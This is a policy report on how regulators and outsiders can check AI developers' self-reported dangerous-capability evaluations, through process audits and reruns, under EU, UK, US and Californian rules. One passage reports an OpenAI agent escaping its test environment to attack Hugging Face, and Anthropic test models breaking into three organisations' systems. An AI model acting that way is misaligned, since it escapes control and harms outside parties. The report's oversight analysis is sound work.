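# Checking self-reported AI evaluations: process audits and independent reruns

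## What is being checked, and the two ways to check it

A self-reported evaluation is a test of an AI model that the model's own developer designs or chooses, runs and reports. Much of what regulators and the public know about the dangerous capabilities of leading models comes from such tests. The large developers publish policies, which the industry calls frontier AI frameworks, that name the capabilities they worry about, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the common approach in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The developer specifies the worrying capabilities in advance, tests whether a model has them, and uses the results to decide what to do next. A threshold is the level of capability at which a policy or law requires further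 safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release.

A lot therefore depends on a test result, and the company that wants to release the model produces it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, and includes in it the pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An outsider who doubts a result can either examine how the company carried out the evaluation (a process audit) or get new test results that do not come from the company (a rerun).

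### A report with one number in it

Suppose a developer sends a regulator a one-page report on a model it is going to release. The developer gave the model 200 cyber tasks. In each one, the model had to break into a small practice computer system and find a hidden string of text (a "capture the flag" exercise). It solved 82, or 41%. The developer's policy sets the threshold for extra safeguards at 50%, or 100 tasks, so the developer concludes that the model doesn't need them.

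The company and its numbers are fictional, but real reports look much like this. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges. That was enough to cross an "alert threshold", which Google sets below the level it regards as critical. On a newer and harder set, the model solved 0 of 13 challenges from end to end, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

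### The links that must hold

The fictional page depends on a chain of seven links. If any of the first six fails, the conclusion is unsupported, though it might still happen to be true. If the seventh fails, the conclusion may be sound but make no difference to anyone's safety.

The first question is whether the 200 tasks measure the ability to carry out harmful cyberattacks. This is a question of construct validity, and capture-the-flag tasks are a standard example of the difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) has reviewers ask whether such exercises test real offensive capability or only skill at puzzles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says that its own narrow cyber tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks. Google's two results show how much the choice of tasks can matter. The older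 challenges test single steps, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, while the newer ones simulate whole attacks with several stages. The same model scored 92% on the hard part of one set and zero on the other, so a company with only one of the sets would have described the model very differently depending on which set it had.

It also matters which version of the model took the test. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints, and the 82 might belong to one several weeks older than the model on sale. Google took its headline cyber figure from the final version of Gemini 3 Pro, but ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations on "a similar earlier version". The outside testers also used an earlier version. Google argued from its general capability tests that the final version had not materially changed, and ran some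 limited extra tests on it as a precaution. This was a sensible way to save effort, but it also assumes that general tests would have detected a change in a specific dangerous skill.

The third link is elicitation, the effort that the developer made to get the model to show its full ability. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute took its present name in February 2025, lists the usual means: better prompts, better settings, extra training on similar tasks, getting round the model's safeguards, and software that gives it tools. The software around the model during a test, with its tools, memory, prompts and limits, is the harness. Computing budget matters as well, and here the arithmetic is simple. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in *k*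 attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a task 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and will almost always do so in 200. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The fictional page does not mention attempts, so 41% could describe a weak model given many attempts or a fairly strong one given a single attempt.

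Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. AISI points out that this will happen if a tester tunes the prompts on the test tasks. Understating the ability is more worrying for a regulator, though, because attackers may try harder than the developer did. Google gives this as a reason for conservative evaluations in its framework.

The fourth link is that the runs happened as the page describes them. If the harness was supposed to give the model a working command line but the connection kept dropping, the equipment caused some of the 118 failures, not the model.

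The fifth is that the developer computed the score correctly and left no run out. A person or program had to decide that each of the 82 tasks counted as solved, and such decisions can require judgment. Google counted 11 of 12 challenges as solved by Gemini 3 Pro, but on two of them the model had used a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both because they judged that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. A stricter rule would have given 9 out of 12. Google disclosed its choice, which was the cautious one because it made the model look more dangerous. Omitted runs are harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose the fictional developer ran its whole suite three times, with 82, 97 and 104 tasks solved, and reported only the first run. Every reported figure would be accurate, but the report would leave out a run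 that crossed the threshold.

Sixth, the conclusion has to follow from the score. The score of 41% is below the 50% threshold, but the company also has to justify the threshold by explaining why a model that solves 99 of these tasks is safe to release without extra safeguards when one that solves 100 is not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risk can be hard. Thresholds can also change. Under Google's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may respond by updating that threshold, provided it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. There can be good reasons to do this, but a checker would still want to know when the fictional company settled on 50% and whether it had seen the score by then.

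Last, the company needs to have acted on the result. Here that means releasing the model it tested, with any ordinary protections assumed on the page, and retesting when the model changes substantially. If the score had been 55%, acting on it would mean having the promised safeguards in place and working.

### Process audits and reruns

In a process audit, the checker examines an evaluation's methods, governance and records without producing new test results. These audits vary widely in depth. A records audit traces one reported result back to the raw logs and transcripts. For the fictional report, the auditor would open the files for all 200 tasks, count the successes herself, and look for runs left out of the total. A management-system audit examines an organisation's standing procedures, such as who may change a threshold, who signs off a release, and how long the company keeps its logs.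 It does not examine any single result, so a company could do well in one without the auditor opening the file on the 82. An auditor can also work from the documents alone, reading the test's design and the reasoning that leads from score to decision.

A rerun is any check in which someone other than the developer produces new test results. In a replication, the checker uses the developer's own test and method, which here means the same 200 tasks, harness and scoring rule. In a fresh test, she uses her own tasks or her own method of running them. A regulator's staff can do either kind of rerun, and so can a contracted evaluator, an outside body that a regulator or developer pays or appoints to do it.

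A spot check is a rerun or a records audit of a sample of the reported results. The checker might rerun 20 of the 200 tasks, or pick one evaluation out of a dozen and go through its logs. What a spot check can establish depends on whether the checker reruns the sample or audits its records.

The table sets out which links each check is meant to reach. How well it does so in practice is a separate matter.

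| Link | Process audit | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures the ability | Reading of the test's design | Fresh test with different tasks |
| The tested checkpoint is the one at issue | Records audit | Either kind, if the checker gets the released model |
| Elicitation was adequate | Reading of the methods; records audit of the transcripts | Fresh test with the checker's own elicitation |
| The runs happened as described | Records audit | Replication, indirectly |
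| The score is correct and complete | Records audit | Replication, indirectly |
| The conclusion follows | Reading of the company's reasoning | None directly |
| The company acted on it | Management-system audit | Tests of the safeguards on the released model |

A rerun checks the developer's report indirectly. A replication that also scores near 82% makes a gross miscount unlikely, but it cannot rule out other runs that the developer didn't report. It also uses the original's design, so if the original tasks measure puzzle-solving, the replication does too. A fresh test avoids that problem but provides little evidence about the developer's honesty or care. If a regulator's own tasks give 60%, the developer may still have counted its 82% correctly on an easier or harder set of tasks, or with a weaker harness.

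### Why "third-party assessment" can mean either

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead sorts third-party assessments by the function they serve for the developer: confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

Confirmation means checking how the developer carried out its assessments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The Forum includes three activities in it. Replication testing means rerunning the developer's evaluations. Methodology review means analysing whether the evaluations are designed to measure what they are supposed to, without running them. Holistic review means checking the argument from the results to the safety claim for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or using only the data that suit the conclusion.

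In robustness work, outsiders run new tests using their own methods, either to measure what the model can do or to attack its safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who help design a test for internal use. Unlike the other categories, supplementation doesn't involve checking a claim.

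The Frontier Model Forum's category of confirmation therefore includes both process audits and reruns. If the fictional developer adds to its page that "a third party confirmed our evaluation", the third party may have put the model through all 200 tasks again, or may have read a document describing them. The Forum reports that replication often reveals implementation errors, sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, and biases in scoring, whereas a methodology review cannot catch errors that emerge only during testing. Putting both activities under one heading hides this difference. The Forum wrote its classification for developers deciding what help to seek and expressly excluded regulatory compliance assessments, so a regulator has no particular reason to adopt it. The Forum also planned a follow-up that would map its terms onto established testing standards, but its *Publications* page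 listed none as of September 2026.

The terms used elsewhere do not settle whether a check includes a rerun. RUSI (2026), from the British defence think tank, defines third-party evaluation as evaluation by an organisation distinct from the model's developer, and leaves the method open. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) sorts assessments by their scope and their independence from the company. Brundage and colleagues, who also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading audits, use "audit" for both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems, so an audit in their sense can include a rerun. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red teaming" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for dramatically different activities, which especially confuses policymakers. It is more useful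 to ask whether anyone outside the company ran the model, and on whose test, than to rely on the label.

Another argument for keeping the two apart is that they are different jobs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. AISI and the evaluation group METR generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that Anthropic had supplied. Buck thinks the two jobs plausibly need very different skills, and sees little benefit in, for example, having the same organisation try to break into a company's systems and judge its overall risk. He also suspects that outsiders will generate only a small part of the facts that matter and the company will report the rest. The analyst would then be several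 steps removed from most of the tests she relies on. He finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two jobs.

The two skills are probably less separate than that. The Frontier Model Forum wants people who know the risk in question to do both kinds of check, because it takes a biologist to replicate a biological evaluation properly and to say whether it was the right evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would answer that somebody has to combine the findings, since a sound test of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the company as a whole, though they accept that a lead auditor might subcontract the specialised work. Buck's point still matters for hiring, because a regulator that recruits people who are good at getting models to perform may not have recruited anyone who can find the flaws in a safety argument.

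A records audit can involve both jobs. The auditor who reads the fictional developer's logs is judging the company's evidence, but if she finds the run with 104 solved tasks, she also uncovers a fact that nobody had reported. She needs to understand harnesses and scoring scripts well enough to notice that run, even though she never runs the model.

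## When the law lets a regulator test the model itself

The developer holds both the logs an auditor needs to trace the 82 solved tasks and the model a tester needs to rerun them. In most countries a regulator has to ask for these, but in the European Union it can demand them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents from the models' developers (which the Act calls "providers"), obtain access to the models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines.

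### Records first, or straight to the model

Article 91 of the Act, as the legal site RGPD reproduces it, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires the provider to draw up, and for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies. For the fictional cyber report, that could include the raw logs. Article 91 can therefore support a records audit, although it doesn't oblige the Commission to request that much detail. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is made.

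In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The compliance ground covers any general-purpose model. The Office may evaluate the model to check whether the provider has met its duties, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The systemic-risk ground covers only models capable enough to threaten, for example, public health or security on a large scale. The Office may evaluate one of these to investigate the risk, and does not first have to find the provider's information insufficient. The article lists an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the Office, as a typical reason to start, but the words "in particular" allow for other reasons.

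Under the compliance ground, if the Commission suspects that the fictional developer miscounted, it must first ask for the files and may run the model only if they leave the matter open. This order is reasonable because a request for files intrudes less on a company than a demand for its model. It also gives the provider some room to argue, since the Act does not define "insufficient". Even full logs of 200 tasks show only what the model did with the developer's harness, not what it would have done with a better one. If the Commission called those logs insufficient, the provider could answer that it had handed over everything it had, and both positions would be fair.

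The Commission does not need to make that argument when it tests a model on the systemic-risk ground. To find out whether a model can carry out real cyberattacks, for example, it may test the model without first requesting any records. The Commission can probably justify testing the most capable models on either ground, in which case the records-first rule mainly protects providers of less capable ones.

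### What the Commission can demand for a test

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026, which took effect on 10 August.

Under this regulation, access may extend to the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. It may include everything the provider's own employees can access. A tester with only an API is in much the same position as a customer, but one with the weights can train the model further or remove its safeguards, as someone who had stolen it might, and so test much more thoroughly what it can be made to do. The Commission isn't always entitled to all of this,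 because the access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation.

The regulation also covers obstruction short of refusal. The provider must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum levels of speed and throughput. These levels matter because a tester who gives a model 200 attempts at each of 200 tasks needs 40,000 runs. A provider could grant access on the first day and still make that test impossible by limiting the number of requests per hour.

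The Commission must set a time limit in every access decision, but the regulation doesn't fix a standard number of days. A provider may ask for more time if it gives reasons before the limit expires, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A provider that saw the Commission's tasks could train its next model on them, which would make them much less useful. But with logging off, the Commission may hold the only full record of its test. Before fining the provider, the Commission must give it the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, redacted where necessary, and at least 21 days to respond. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may see more of the file,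 though not the Commission's internal documents. Commission testers, like developers, therefore need logs that can withstand hostile scrutiny.

The Commission can run the test with its own staff or appoint independent experts. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission's regulation requires it to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments to evaluate for the Commission, and contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have excluded many people who know how to do this work, since developers are their usual clients. The provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission may end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt. To save time, the Commission can set up a standing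 list of experts through an open call and pick from it without a further selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

In urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before an investigation ends, or even without opening formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and a records audit or a quick test could provide the grounds for one.

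### What the developer's own report must contain

Most of the information the Commission receives will still come from providers. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models that pose systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how. The Code is optional, and a provider may use other appropriate methods to show that it meets the Act's requirements, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

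A provider that follows the Code's safety and security chapter sends the AI Office a "Model Report" on each such model around the time of its release. In it, the provider has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe what would make them unacceptable. It also has to describe the evaluations' tasks, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The fictional one-page report would fail on almost all of these points. Checking five samples would be a very small records audit, and the developer would draw the samples itself. They would give a reader an idea of what the runs looked like, but they are far too few to check a count of 82.

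The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to assess the model, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The provider appoints these evaluators, unlike in an Article 92 test, where the Commission chooses the tester and the terms.

In July 2026 the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission published the Office's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, in October. The Office's current view, which may change, is that qualified and independent evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned, be skilled in evaluation, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

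Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, doubts that such access and reporting are enough. She argues that providers make decisions that affect a model's safety, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her complaint is somewhat overstated, because a Model Report has to give reasons for going ahead and Article 91 allows further questions. But a provider can fully describe its scoring rule without mentioning a stricter one it considered and rejected, and the Commission would have to know to ask about it.

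A company that breaches any of these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for any company with a turnover above €500 million. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the ceiling under Article 101 also applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or obstructs an evaluation. A company that expected a very bad result might still prefer the fine to the test. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

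### What the Commission has done since August 2026

So far the AI Office has asked for documents. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and who is therefore well placed to know, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

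Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outsiders should carry out an evaluation because, Virkkunen said, the models are now so advanced that assessing them takes great expertise and enough time.

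Providers of general-purpose models face fines if they ignore a request under Article 91, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes a "simple" request that a company could leave unanswered, but that kind falls under separate rules for certain AI systems that the Office supervises.

The Commission had a particular reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the recipients. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. Before sending its requests, the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If it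 also finds the formal answers insufficient, it will have met the condition for testing on the compliance ground.

The Office does not seem to have carried out an Article 92 evaluation. Mätzler's December 2026 account mentions none, and neither do the autumn press reports. He does report that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

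The Commission began buying tests well before it could demand access to models. In May 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, in six lots, for help in assessing systemic risks, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The work includes evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, according to the tender notice in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, a research organisation, will lead the group for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models. These contracts give the Commission new tests of its own, so it won't have to rely on the developer's tasks. They don't give contractors a right to access any provider's model, which requires the Commission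 to issue an Article 92 decision or get the provider's consent.

The Office is also looking at more continuous checks. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation". This approach gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. Hungary has proposed going further and putting EU safety teams inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could do a process audit and a rerun in the same week, but the workshop's questions include what evaluators should have access to and for how long.

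### Models that are not yet on sale

The fictional developer sent its report before releasing the model, when a regulator would most like to check it but the Commission's powers are least certain. Articles 91 and 92 apply to general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* quotes, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, the Commission may have to wait for the release to demand access.

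The models involved in the July incidents were still in testing, and lawyers now disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

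Even if courts accept that view, it does little to help anyone verify a report before release, because the power would arise only after the model had got out and affected the market. The interim measures include preventing a model from being made available, but they require a prima facie breach of the Act, and the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to widen the Act's definition.

### Testing by agreement

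Governments that test models before release mostly do so because the developers let them. No statute entitles the UK's AI Security Institute to access a company's model, so it works by agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also relies on voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. US state laws don't provide a right of access either, and California's relies mainly on disclosure.

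Both bodies have tested models before release, which the Commission may not be able to require. But a developer can refuse these tests without being fined, and if it agrees, it has a say in which checkpoint the testers get, how deep their access goes and how many days they have. Testers who want access to the next model also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The wait for access to a model can vary widely. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September 2026. It obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5 five months after the company's first announcement in April, and three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. During that wait, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to ask for access. The Commission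 has not said whether political pressure led to the handover. The power to test is in Article 92, although Clubic presents the tests as an application of Article 55, which puts duties on providers. With a five-month wait, a reported result could easily be checked only after the decision that depended on it had been made.

A government that hires outside experts still needs a company's consent to test its model, unless the law lets it compel access. The UK government hired an outside partner for AISI's work on cyber and autonomous capabilities (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, 2025). The US centre has bought biological evaluations from SecureBio (2026), which is now also a member of FAR.AI's group for the Commission. SecureBio may therefore write tests for both the US centre and the Commission, but only the Commission can compel a company to submit its model to them.

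China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm when launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms on request, and give technical support. These duties give officials a legal basis for examining a provider's records and inspecting its service. The Measures do not require officials to question a model themselves before the public can use it, though officials may do more in practice.

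## California's move from mandatory audits to disclosure, and what followed

California relies mainly on disclosure today, but in 2024 its legislature voted to require the developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state, so the requirement would have covered much of the industry. But it would not have required anyone outside those companies to test a model.

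### What SB 1047's auditor would have examined

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, SB 1047, and both houses passed it in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the developer of such a model to write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

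From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it was meeting these duties. The auditor would have had to report any breaches and assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether it had given senior staff the power to enforce the rules. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, but no right to run the model and no duty to produce new test results. This would have been a process audit, mostly of the developer's management system.

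For the fictional cyber report, the auditor would have asked whether the company had a testing procedure, followed it and kept the records. She might have opened the 200 logs while checking the records and found the unreported run with 104 solved tasks, but she would not have had to recount the 82. She could also have criticised the choice of tasks, because the bill called for a testing procedure that used "reasonable care" to find out whether a model was dangerous. How far she went would have depended on how she read that phrase, at least until the state issued rules for auditors.

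One clause required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. But the bill didn't appoint anyone to do the replication. The state's Attorney General could demand the full safety protocol and the full audit report, but replicating the tests would also require access to the model.

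The timetable also had problems. The audit was annual and not tied to a model's release, so a model could be on sale for months before an auditor looked at its evaluations. The audit duty also began a year before the state's deadline for issuing binding rules on how to audit. Until the rules were issued, auditors would have had to follow "best practices", and the field had hardly any. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis proposed starting the audits in 2028, which would have allowed the rules to come first.

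### The veto and the second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with auditing. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he feared that it would give the public a false sense of security. R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* also quotes him as wanting regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and complaining that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

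The wider fight over the bill was also mostly about issues other than the audit, such as liability and the effect on developers who give their models away. Supporters thought that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety work, and the audit was one way to address that. Opponents already considered the bill too burdensome and thought the audit added to the problem.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state should trust them to design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies should then be able to verify the companies' claims. The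 2025 report cited the tobacco industry as a historical example because cigarette makers had known more about the harm from smoking than they told the public.

Wiener turned much of this advice into a new bill, SB 53. The summer 2025 version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. This was again a process audit, but narrower than the one in SB 1047, because a company could pass by following an undemanding protocol it had written itself. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote in September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

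### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

The enacted law puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets its thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it uses outside parties in those assessments. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

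A company that used no outside evaluators can meet the duty by saying so. The fictional one-page report would come fairly close to satisfying this part of SB 53, because it summarises an assessment and gives the result. The company would mainly need to add a sentence about outside evaluators. The law doesn't require the company to report how many attempts the model had at each task or what harness it used. It also omits SB 1047's requirement to keep records good enough for a replication.

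SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a company's compliance with its own framework. The ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law also protects whistleblowers. Covered employees may tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

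### Whether disclosure alone can catch a bad report

Critics often say that, without verification, such a law catches only blatant falsehoods. In the fictional report, the company would have broken the law if it had invented the figure of 82. It probably also broke the law if it ran the suite three times and published only the lowest score, since the statement would be misleading. But to enforce the law in that case, the Attorney General would have to learn about the other two runs, and she would have no reason to suspect them from the published summary.

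The whistleblower rules help here, because someone at the company ran the suite, saw the score of 104 and can report it. The law can therefore expose quite subtle deceptions if an employee recognises the problem and is willing to speak. It is much weaker against honest mistakes. If the company used a poor harness and accurately reported a score it believed, there is no lie to expose, and perhaps nobody inside knows that anything is wrong. Poor elicitation may well be more common than fraud, and disclosure alone does little about it. The criticism is therefore too strong, but it holds for the errors that a regulator has most reason to worry about.

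The usual argument against an audit mandate is that it would have been premature, because there were no agreed standards and few qualified auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce also called AB 1405, a later bill to register AI auditors, premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the Chamber's representative warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses depend on.

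The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but its objection has substance. SB 1047 would have required audits to begin before the rules for auditors were due. A poor audit can also do harm if it leads people to trust a result they would otherwise have questioned. The comparison with accounting helps the Chamber as much as the Coalition, because financial auditors can work from accounting standards, while AI auditors have no comparable agreement on how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

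Saying that audits were premature is a weak reason to drop the clause from SB 53, though. The audits would not have started until 2030, which left more than four years to write standards and train people. It is also hard to see why firms would build an expensive auditing business before anyone had to buy audits. A better argument against the clause is that it would have written the wrong kind of audit into law. An annual check that a company had followed its own protocol would not have caught a poor harness or badly chosen tasks.

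Even sympathetic observers think that verification needs work. Ziosi's co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to lead the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic. The group calls SB 53 a critical first step, but also says that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California began to build a supply of AI auditors on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California.

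Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" implemented for a model that are necessary for compliance with state law. This report calls that a process audit. Before settling on this definition, the legislature considered a broader audit. In one draft of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the audit would have assessed whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, which would often have required the auditor to run the model. A California Assembly committee analysis of another draft describes an "advanced safety standard" for models that substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

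SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, but legislators replaced the whole text. In the first AI version, private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified models as safe, and certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries. A later draft reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the law as signed, a court may treat the fact that an audit took place as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

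Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear. That possibility gives companies some reason to buy an audit. But a clean audit of a company's procedures would not be evidence that its model achieved a reported score, such as 41%.

AB 1405 sets out what a registered auditor must deliver. As CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, her report must cover:

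- the scope and results of the audit, with the documents that support them
- measures that would address each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope
- what she did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access she had

The last item could be the most useful to a reader of the fictional report. An auditor who saw the company's policies but not its logs would have to disclose that she had not seen the logs. But she must give the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. SB 1047 would have required the developer to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

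To keep auditors independent, the law also bars them from checking their own work and bars firms from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

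From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The definition of a covered audit seems to exclude the work of a laboratory that only reruns tests, because the laboratory does not assess a company's controls. It would therefore not need to register, although its work may require more technical skill. This is arguable because the definition includes the word "systems", and a tester who attacks the filters that block dangerous requests might be assessing a system implemented for the model.

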